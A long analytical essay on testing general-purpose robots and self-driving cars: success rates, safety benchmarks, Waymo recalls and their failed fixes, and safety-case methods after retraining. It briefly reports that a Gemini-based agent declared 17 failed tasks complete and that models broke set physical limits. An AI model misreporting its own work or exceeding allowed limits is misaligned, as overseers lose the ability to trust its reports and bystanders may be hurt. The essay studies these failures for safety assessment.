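Robots do better in familiar places and at familiar tasks. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks in its training data, but only 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The failure rate therefore at least doubles. They add that the dataset is too large for anyone to be sure which tasks are truly new.

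They tested instruction following in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, using 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. An earlier model from the same company, described in *π0.5* (2025), put items in drawers and dishes in sinks in three kitchens and three bedrooms that were new to it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that claims about unseen objects depend on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. The same applies to homes. By the calculation used for clean records, a robot that works in all three kitchens tested could still fail in up to 63 per cent of kitchens. Success in all six rooms lowers that limit to 39 per cent. These trials show that robots can work in new homes, but they included far too few homes to show that robots usually do.

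Success also depends on the task and the robot's hand. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which can control an entire humanoid, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2*, by the software company eesel AI, reports success rates taken from DeepMind's charts. A two-fingered gripper achieved 89.6 per cent on precise insertion, while a five-fingered hand achieved 40 per cent on a ziplock bag task and 36 per cent on screwing in a light bulb. An average over such different tasks would mostly reflect which tasks the developer chose.

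Perturbation tests change one thing at a time to find out what a policy relies on. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) varies textures and object positions in simulated copies of real scenes. This is hard to do in RoboArena because its evaluators choose their own scenes. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) notes that researchers had mostly used video models to evaluate robots in conditions close to the training data, and aims to extend their use to unfamiliar conditions.

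### More data and further training

Adding training data can make a robot worse if its model can't distinguish good examples from bad. Ai and colleagues sorted their recordings of people folding laundry by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent and on all of them. Models trained without labels for quality and speed could get worse as poorer recordings were added, while models trained with the labels kept improving.

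Variety also mattered, since removing the 20 per cent of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unseen tasks much more than removing a random 20 per cent. These results help in choosing what data to collect, but testing four dataset sizes on one laundry task gives no basis for predicting how many failures another thousand hours of data would remove.

Learning from the robot's own attempts has produced clearer gains. Amin and colleagues collected 300 autonomous attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two RECAP rounds, with no human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90 per cent, and the two together raised the number of items folded per hour by 50 per cent. Box assembly needed more data, and each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections.

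RECAP produced a specialist model for each task, and testing a specialist only on its own task cannot show what it has forgotten. π0.7 partly addresses this problem. It is a single model whose training data included the specialists' attempts, and it roughly matched each specialist on that specialist's task. This is good evidence that one model can hold several difficult skills, but only for the skills tested.

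Checking all the others would take a lot of robot time. Detecting a drop in success rate from 95 to 90 per cent on one task takes about 435 attempts with each release. For a robot with 100 tasks, that is 43,500 attempts per release, or about 3,600 hours at five minutes each. Twenty robots could do it in just over a week if they ran continuously and someone reset the scene after every attempt.

### Failed tasks and harm

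Most of these failures hurt nobody. In RECAP's box trials, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time. A robot can also do harm while succeeding at its task, for example if it folds every shirt but knocks a lamp onto the floor.

Scoring rules often mix safety with task performance. In π0.7's zucchini test, the robot earns one point for picking up the knife correctly, one for cutting thin, even slices and one for safely returning the knife to its place. If two robots both pick up the knife correctly, one that slices well but leaves the knife somewhere dangerous gets the same score as one that slices badly but returns the knife safely. In the test of driving through a door, bumping into the doorway also loses the robot one point.

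Developers should count harmful events separately from failures as a whole, and harmful events will be much rarer. If a robot fails once in 20 attempts and one failure in 50 causes harm, harm occurs once in 1,000 attempts. A trial of 50 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful event.

### Tests of physical safety

Researchers have tried to test whether models recognise danger, rather than wait for accidents. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark began as a set of questions in text and images, some of them based on US hospital injury reports. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scored its models by how often they agreed with people about what was safe. The developers had trained some of these models on similar questions, so their scores may overstate how well the models judge unfamiliar dangers.

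The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, added video and physical limits. One scenario, shown in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), is based on a report of a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case. The *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* page explains that the benchmark's developers also used generative models to make videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe. Another part of the benchmark gives a model the limits of a particular robot, such as the force it may use, and checks whether the model respects them. *ARC* (2026) reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke such limits at least 30 per cent of the time. Those models date from 2025, and DeepMind reports significant gains since then.

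A model can answer every question correctly and still control an arm badly. ASIMOV-Agentic, which DeepMind introduced with Gemini Robotics 2, tests something closer to the robot's behaviour. It measures whether a reasoning model that instructs a VLA model, which moves the robot, refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. *ARC* objects that passing such a test doesn't establish what a particular robot should be allowed to do at a particular site. *ARC* is promoting its own compliance scheme, but the objection is sound, because an action that is safe in an empty warehouse may be dangerous in a nursery.

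Google DeepMind supplements the model's judgement with other safeguards. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. As with a car's sensors, the extra layers add less safety the more often they fail together.

### Failure detectors

A robot that notices its own mistakes can stop or try again. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that watches video for spills, slips and misalignments. The model assigned video frames to the correct one of five task stages 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. It identified the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second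 covers 1.5 metres in that time, so if a safety stop were equally late, the person could cross the whole separation distance.

None of these figures separates missed dangers from false alarms. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and ten become dangerous. A detector that misses 10 per cent of dangerous attempts and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe ones will catch nine of the ten but also raise about 50 false alarms. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms will be real, so staff may start to ignore them.

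Agents can misjudge whether they have completed a task. In *Robo-Harness K1*, an agent using Gemini with camera images alone failed 50 of 60 simulated tasks. In 17 of those failures, it declared the task finished. A robot that wrongly concludes it has turned off a stove has no reason to check the stove again.

### How robot evidence compares with road evidence

Waymo can use miles driven to compare its cars with human drivers, and outsiders can use them to compare operators. General-purpose robots have no common unit like this. Ultra counts the share of a packing shift that its robots handle alone, Weave counts interventions per load of laundry, and laboratories count attempts. Hours of operation aren't comparable either, because an hour of folding towels exposes people to different risks from an hour of cooking. US operators of automated driving systems also have to report their crashes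 to NHTSA, but public incident reports are scarce for general-purpose robots. Some robot mistakes, such as leaving a tap running, may create no record, whereas a robotaxi crash may set off airbags and bring the police.

Robots have one advantage over cars in testing, because they can repeat short tasks quickly. A thousand robots working nonstop, at five minutes per task, would complete three million tasks in about ten days. If none caused harm, the harm rate for that mix of tasks would be below one in a million. Robots in homes need a harm rate about that low. At 20 tasks a day, a robot that caused harm once in 1,000 tasks would do so every 50 days, and 10,000 such robots would cause 200 incidents a day. But a clean record of folding towels does not show that a robot can fry food safely, and retraining a robot's model raises the same doubts as retraining a car's.

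Most robot arms also carry far less kinetic energy than a moving car. A two-tonne car at 25 miles per hour has about 125,000 joules, while ten kilograms of arm and load moving at one metre per second has five joules. But kinetic energy is a poor guide to the danger of knives, hot oil or medicines, most of which can injure someone even when the robot is moving slowly.

Stopping is also usually easier for a robot than for a car. An arm bolted to a bench can lock its joints, whereas a car that stops on a freeway becomes an obstacle. But an arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame or pressing someone's hand against a table prolongs the danger.

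A humanoid needs powered motors to stay upright. If a 70-kilogram humanoid loses power with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, its fall releases about 620 joules, over a hundred times the energy of the moving arm. Hansen and Xu report that their model halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. The robot must keep balancing while it waits, so a safe stop depends on working motors, sensors and balance control. Developers therefore need to test the stop, including in mid-stride and with a heavy load, and repeat those tests whenever they retrain the part of the model that controls balance.

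## Recalls and investigations of robotaxi fixes

The public record of what happened after a developer fixed a fault is fuller for robotaxis than for general-purpose robots, which have almost none. When Waymo decides that its driving software has a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA that lists what went wrong and when, and what the company changed. Waymo owns the fleet and installs new software itself, often before it files, so no car goes back to a garage. Comparing these reports with what the cars did afterwards is the closest thing to a test of whether a fix lasts on real roads.

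### The update that made cars pass school buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include city buses and school buses. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that this feature began making cars pass stopped school buses after the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus. The car would then drive past the extended stop arm to get out of the way.

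The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and passed it before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, but the company only later recognised it as the first of its kind. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software prioritises staying stopped for a school bus over not blocking other vehicles. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 systems, all of which had already been running the corrected software for two weeks.

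By Waymo's account, this was a regression, a negative flip on public roads. Waymo does not say whether engineers retrained the prediction model or changed it in some other way, so the case is evidence about software updates in general, not specifically about retraining. But retraining could easily cause the same kind of fault. The new predictions may well have been more accurate on average, and the feature that used them had not changed, so separate tests of the predictions and the feature could have missed the fault.

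Waymo's published collision avoidance tests would probably have missed the fault too, because they count collisions and none of these cars hit anything. Developers have to write a separate test to check a release for violations of school bus law.

Waymo links 12 traffic citations to the fault, all issued between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, its cars would have driven about 18 million miles in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November, which works out to one of these citations every 1.5 million miles. Waymo's cars are in injury crashes at about the same rate.

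Counting citations also understates the problem, since the 22 September event did not lead to one. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses from the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). That period starts three months before the August release, so the changed predictions may not explain all six.

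Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the school bus fault was old, it raises the question of why Waymo had not noticed or corrected it, and if it was new, it undermines safety claims based on miles driven with different software. Waymo's filing supports the view that the fault was new. Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, and by the company's own account, those miles could not have revealed the fault its cars had two months later.

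### What happened after the hotfix

Waymo believed the hotfix had worked. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient.

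By late January 2026 the district had counted 23 violations, up from 19, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. On 23 January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own investigation.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident. Just before eight in the morning on 12 January, a school bus stopped on an undivided Austin street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise its cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No",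 and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

This failure differs from the one that the hotfix addressed. The car had stopped where it should, and the software had sent the right query to a human assistant. The car then passed the bus because the assistant gave the wrong answer, and retraining the software on school buses would not correct the assistant's error. A runtime guard could hold the car in place while its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. But the software presumably sent the query because it could not reliably identify what the cameras had detected, so the guard would need a more reliable detector than the existing one.

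A new release can also change how much harm the assistants' mistakes do. Suppose a car asks for help at one stopped bus in 20, and assistants wrongly clear it to proceed one time in 100. Their mistakes then send a car past one stopped bus in 2,000. If the next release is more cautious and asks at one bus in five, this rises to one in 500, even though neither the model nor the assistants have become worse. Developers therefore have to test the car and its assistants together, and repeat the test when a release changes how often the car asks for help.

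### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the agency also wants to know what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

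NHTSA's finding that a majority of incidents came after the remedy is compatible with a large improvement, but not with a complete fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles. Schools were open for roughly 38 of the weeks between the end of the hotfix and the opening of the query, and the fleet was growing. If the fleet averaged three million miles a week, it drove about 114 million miles in those weeks. Equal numbers of incidents before and after the remedy would then mean that incidents per mile had fallen by 84 per cent.

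Waymo's reply is also somewhat informative. Before the remedy took full effect, the cars received 12 citations at about 1.6 a week, so ten school weeks at that rate would bring about 16. If the cars received none in ten weeks of the autumn term of 2026, the 95 per cent upper bound on the expected number is 3, which implies that the citation rate fell by about four-fifths or more. This assumes that the police were as ready to issue citations as before. A citation also requires a witness or a camera. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on someone witnessing the violation.

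Koopman counts two failed fixes for this problem, and asks how outsiders can be confident the next time a company announces that it has fixed a fault. In its filing, Waymo mentions only a "successful validation" before the hotfix. Waymo would have been more convincing if it had published how many school bus scenarios the new software had passed, how many of those the engineers had held back while designing the fix, and whether the tests included remote assistance.

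### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

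On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, told CBS that the car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it. Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day and recalled 3,871 systems in June.

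The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also made remote assistants better able to help a car that has entered a zone. Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, though MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the resumption to late July.

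The three cars that drove into the Route 101 closure on 5 November had this remedy or a later version of it. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. The June remedy had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and reports of the traffic break do not mention one.

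The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, calling the driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had kept entering active work zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after the May incidents. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). A week after the ban took effect, the DMV had given no date for a decision.

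The incidents came in clusters. The 13 incursions in the recall report happened on only three days, and three more cars made incursions on a fourth day. Every car in a fleet has the same software and may well make the same mistake at the same cones, so the 16 incursions are far from independent. Because the incidents cluster, a simple precaution would be to route the rest of the fleet away from a place as soon as one car makes a mistake there.

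Clustering makes it hard to tell from driving on public roads whether a fix has worked. Waymo's cars had three such days in their first six months of freeway service, or one every two months on average. If these days occur at random, a fleet with no software improvement would still have about a 14 per cent chance (e^(−2)) of going four months without another, so four such months would be fairly weak evidence that the fault was fixed. The recall report also mentions "other events" without counting them, so the true rate may have been higher.

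### Flooded roads

In Waymo's third case, the remedy did not depend on changing how the cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 systems with the same limitation.

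The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA (2026) told it to file again with a description of that remedy.

Narrowing the operational design domain does not change the driving software, so it cannot introduce a regression. Waymo's restrictions took effect within hours, while the school bus hotfix took eight weeks from the first known event to reach every car. But the restrictions work only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions covered too little.

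### Telling the causes apart

A fix can fail for several reasons, and each calls for a different check before release.

| Cause | Likely example | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | School buses, autumn 2025 | Rerun earlier scenarios, and test for traffic law as well as collisions |
| New conditions | Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Compare the new roads with the conditions that tests have covered |
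| Incomplete fix | Closed lanes on Route 101, November 2026 | Test on variations of the failure that engineers did not see while designing the fix |
| Human assistance | School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Give assistants recorded scenes with known answers |

The range of software that a recall covers can indicate when a fault arose. The school bus recall covers only software from 20 August to 5 November 2025, because earlier versions did not behave that way. The construction and flood recalls go back to 17 March 2022, so Waymo evidently did not trace those faults to a recent update. The cars had probably never handled freeway closures well, but this mattered little until they began carrying passengers on freeways.

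The cause of the November incursions is less certain, and the DMV's statement does not identify it. The June fix may have covered too few kinds of closure, or the closure may have looked unlike anything in the tests. A later release may also have undone the fix, since on an eleven-week cycle Waymo would have replaced the June software by early November. What Waymo should do next depends on the cause. If a later release undid the fix, Waymo's checks between releases are inadequate, whereas an incomplete fix would mean that its engineers misjudged how varied construction zones are.

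In the school bus case, the software prioritized not blocking traffic over staying stopped. In at least some of the May incursions, it may similarly have prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over keeping out of a closed lane. Both of the prioritized goals are sensible, and a car that ignored either would be dangerous in other situations. Waymo corrected the faults by changing which goal comes first, which can affect the car's behavior wherever the goals conflict. For example, a car that now waits for every school bus might block an ambulance behind it. The developer needs to test those situations as well as the one that prompted the recall.

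### Tesla's driverless cars

Outsiders know much less about Tesla's fixes. On 4 September 2026 NHTSA announced an audit of Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and had begun operating in Austin. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) put the number of vehicles at about 1,000.

American carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. Abraham (2026), in *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*, explains that NHTSA is auditing Tesla's certification to check whether it was accurate and whether Tesla based it on a decision that some requirements do not apply to automated vehicles. The audit does not mean that NHTSA has found anything wrong. It covers the vehicle's design, not how its software drives, so it will not show whether Tesla's updates correct driving errors.

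Crash reports are not much more helpful. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek, lists four crashes in driverless service and four with a test driver. The driverless crashes were minor, and the Cybercab was not at fault in two of them. Two of the test crashes caused minor injuries, and one happened at 53 miles per hour. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four test crashes as confidential business information, so nobody outside the company and NHTSA can tell what the software did or whether a later release would do the same.

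Waymo's faults are better known than Tesla's partly because Waymo's recall reports explain them. A longer list of published faults is therefore poor evidence that Waymo's cars are worse.

### Rates, successful fixes and human drivers

Peña's claim that Waymo's cars are better than human drivers around school buses conflicts with Koopman's rough estimate that their record there is "perhaps 10x worse". Resolving the conflict requires knowing how often the cars meet a stopped school bus, and that figure is missing. If they meet one every 500 miles, the 18 million miles driven on the faulty release included 36,000 encounters, and the cars were cited in one of every 3,000. If they meet one every 5,000 miles, they were cited in one of every 300. These rates differ by a factor of ten, as much as the gap Koopman describes. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number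 of encounters for each vehicle, with a deadline of 20 January 2026. Publishing the total would do more to settle the disagreement than another count of violations.

Human drivers set a low standard for stopping at buses. On 12 January, people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus in Austin. Four passed while the sixth vehicle, a Waymo, was stopped, and the fifth followed it past the bus. But Koopman reports that only about 2 per cent of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras are caught again. People evidently change their behaviour after one penalty, while Waymo's cars went on passing buses after a dozen citations and a recall. The comparison is not quite fair, because Waymo's fleet drives far more than any one person. Still, Waymo can correct every car at once, which no police force can do with human drivers, so it is reasonable to expect its fixes to work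 better than a fine.

Case histories also leave out most of the fixes that work. Waymo issued an earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, after collisions with chains and gates. It covered software released before 7 November 2024. If that fix worked, no agency had reason to write about it again. Investigators look for fixes that failed, so the failure rate among the fixes they examine is a poor guide to the rate among all fixes. To estimate the overall rate, an assessor would need Waymo's internal list of every fault it has tried to correct and how many times each came back.

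The NTSB's final report may supply some of the missing detail on school buses. Koopman expects it 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened. With a new release every eleven weeks, Waymo would have replaced the software involved in the January incident four to nine times by then.

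## Safety cases and their revision after retraining

A safety case is a written argument that a release is safe enough to deploy. In it, the developer has to combine very different kinds of evidence, none of which is sufficient alone. Regulators of nuclear power and air traffic control already require safety cases. UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL published in 2020, applies the method to self-driving vehicles.

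### A small case for one claim

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the vehicle stays stopped for a school bus with active signals". Nobody can test this claim as written because it doesn't state how often the car may fail or on which roads. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) describe Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that calls replacing an abstract claim with a specific one "concretion". To give an illustrative target, the specific claim might be that the car passes a stopped school bus with active signals in fewer than one of every 10,000 encounters on the streets where the release operates.

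The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones:

- The car detects the bus and its signals in time to stop.
- It stops wherever the law requires it to.
- It keeps waiting while the signals are active, even if it is holding up traffic.
- Remote assistants do not tell it to drive on.

A side claim justifies the breakdown. Here, the claim is that a car can pass a stopped bus only by failing in one of these four ways. The case also includes explicit assumptions, for instance that all school buses in the area have the same kinds of lights and stop arms as those in the training data.

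Developers then attach evidence to the smaller claims.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Road record | 30,000 encounters without a violation would support the target | Most encounters involved earlier releases, and some violations go unnoticed |
| Training experiments | More school bus examples reduce failures | Whether the same training made the car worse elsewhere |
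| Held-out scenarios | 300 passes rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent | Whether simulated buses and traffic match real ones |
| Repeated physical trials, as with robots | The real sensors, software and brakes work together | How the car responds to other buses on other roads |
| Coverage measures | A list of untested combinations of road, light and bus type | Situations missing from the list |
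| Proof for a runtime guard | The car stays still while the guard detects an extended stop arm | Whether the guard detects the arm |
| Investigations of earlier fixes | Causes of failure that have already occurred | Causes that nobody has met yet |

The road record alone, 30,000 encounters with stopped school buses, would take just under four weeks to collect if the fleet drives four million miles a week and meets a stopped bus every 500 miles. If it meets one every 5,000 miles, collection would take about 37 weeks, over three times as long as an eleven-week release stays in service.

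A defeater is a reason a claim may be false or the evidence may not support it. The developer has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. One defeater for the claim about waiting is that another part of the software may command the car to move out of the bus's way, as happened in Waymo's cars in autumn 2025.

The safety case can reveal a problem before anyone runs a test. In the earlier remote assistance example, the assistants' mistakes alone sent the car past one stopped bus in 2,000. That is five times the rate allowed for all causes combined, so the top claim would be false even if the driving model were perfect.

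In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) call an argument valid if its premises support its conclusion well enough, and sound if those premises are also true. Retraining can make a premise false even when the written argument hasn't changed.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 prompts engineers with questions of the form "Have you considered this?" and lets them choose the techniques. It also calls for independent assessment, monitoring after deployment, and analysis of how each change to the system affects the safety case.

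Wagner and Carlan work at Edge Case Research, a consultancy that helped write UL 4600. In their template for a safety case under the standard, the developer argues that its organisation is trustworthy, that its engineers designed and tested the system rigorously, and that it deals properly with hazards it discovers in operation. They warn developers against setting low initial goals in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs. The warning applies to scale-and-retrain development because being able to correct failures later does not show that the current release is safe.

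UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers a single machine-learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its six stages using a detector for stop signs. The same stages would work for a detector of school bus stop arms:

1. Engineers identify how the detector could contribute to a hazard, here by missing an arm.
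2. They turn the vehicle's safety requirement into a measurable one for the detector, such as a maximum miss rate at 50 metres.
3. They specify the data, including the bus types, distances and weather it must contain.
4. They train candidate models and record why they chose one. Several may meet the requirements but differ in how they trade missed arms against false detections.
5. They verify the chosen model on separate data, with extra examples of hard cases such as fog in low light. This verification has to be independent of development.
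6. They test the model again on the car's own computer, where a compressed version may be less accurate, and monitor whether their assumptions still hold in service.

AMLAS has led to revisions in practice. Paterson and colleagues report that hospital staff use an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer, and that its safety case followed AMLAS. Using the system revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which it correctly detects cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue. The team then went back to the hazard analysis.

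The method suits detectors better than planners. It mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say that reinforcement learning needs further work. An end-to-end driving model may have no separate stop-arm detector to assess, and its developers cannot label a single correct path for every scene.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes Waymo's Safety Framework from its Safety Case. The framework is a set of methods and decision procedures for approving each release. The safety case is the argument that applying the framework consistently will keep every release acceptably safe. After retraining, Waymo can therefore put the new release through the framework without rewriting the whole safety case.

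This arrangement is practical for a company that releases often, but a failure in one release can cast doubt on the whole safety case. Waymo's review presumably approved the August 2025 release before its cars began passing stopped school buses. If so, the fault was also a defeater for the safety case, because it showed that Waymo could follow its framework and still approve software with a serious fault.

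Waymo (2023) sorts hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational layers. For the school bus claim, the sensors belong to the architectural layer, the decision to keep waiting to the behavioural, and the remote assistants to the operational. Waymo assesses a release against twelve criteria, each applying to one or more of these layers. They include cybersecurity, collision avoidance tests, predicted collision rates, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists.

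The criterion closest to the school bus claim covers compliance with traffic law. Engineers turn the law into testable requirements, set minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and compare the predicted rate of violations with a target. Another criterion limits improper stops and delays to other vehicles. A release could improve on one criterion and get worse on the other, so reviewers need to look at them together.

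Waymo's criterion for predicted collisions explicitly compares a release with earlier ones, but the published criterion for road rules compares it only with targets. Suppose the target is one violation per 1,000 school bus encounters, the old release commits one per 10,000 and the new release commits one per 1,500. The new release meets the target although its violation rate is nearly seven times as high as the old release's. Waymo may well compare violation rates between releases internally, but it would be better to make this comparison part of the criterion.

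Favarò and colleagues do not publish Waymo's targets. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use. They say that nobody can yet combine all the risks of a self-driving system into one number, so the final decision depends on judgement. Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. It has used its framework to judge real releases, but outsiders cannot check by what margin those releases passed.

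### Cases for end-to-end systems

Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, apply Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, the company's end-to-end driving system. They divide the safety case into requirements, testing and post-deployment work, then into 15 stages of development. At each stage they ask about people, tools, materials, methods and organisation, and about how to measure the quality of each. This produces at least 150 smaller cases, which they record in spreadsheets because a diagram would be unmanageable.

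The published study fills in three of the 15 worksheets. These list the documents that should support each claim, such as requirements reports, audit reports and the CVs of test managers. They contain no driving results and no release decision. For the school bus claim, they could show that a qualified person planned the tests, but not that the car stayed stopped. The worksheets also have no column for defeaters, one of Assurance 2.0's main additions to older methods. Chen and colleagues show a way to organise a very large case, and acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence.

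A car that takes spoken or written instructions may be given dangerous ones. For example, a passenger who is late might tell it to go around the school bus. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents RAISE, a method with two reusable argument patterns, one for showing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for showing that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but be useless.

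RAISE has been tried on SimLingo, a research VLA model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. The analysis covered nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and what a dangerous or safe instruction would lead to in each. The resulting safety case is partial, applies to a simulated system, and was not used to approve a real release. It also depends on perception. For example, the instruction "drive on" is dangerous until a school bus retracts its stop arm, so the car must detect the arm to reject the instruction correctly.

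### Matching reassessment to the change

By default, a retrained model needs a complete new assessment, because engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect it (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, 2023). Complete reassessment is expensive and may lead a developer to delay an urgent correction.

Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, which would keep the unaffected parts of a safety case and reassess the rest. When engineers write the original case, they also create monitors for its assumptions. For example, if they assume that only adults will speak to a speech recogniser, a monitor raises an alert when it detects a child's voice. After an alert, or when developers want to improve the model, people assess which claims the change affects. They may decide to restrict where the system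 operates instead of retraining it. If they retrain it, they choose a method that limits how much of the case they have to redo.

The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze part of a network and train only the remaining layers on new data. Engineers might then be able to keep the evidence about the frozen layers and the old data, but Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a model that learns incrementally.

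Changing a few weights can have a large effect on one decision. Suppose a network's last layer keeps the car waiting whenever 3a − 2b is positive, where a is the strength of the evidence for a stop signal and b is the strength of the evidence that the car is blocking someone. At a school bus with a = 0.7 and b = 1, the score is 0.1 and the car waits. If retraining changes the second weight from 2 to 2.2, the score becomes −0.1 and the car drives on, even if all the earlier layers stay frozen. With a clearer signal, a = 1, the score falls only from 1 to 0.8 and the car still waits.

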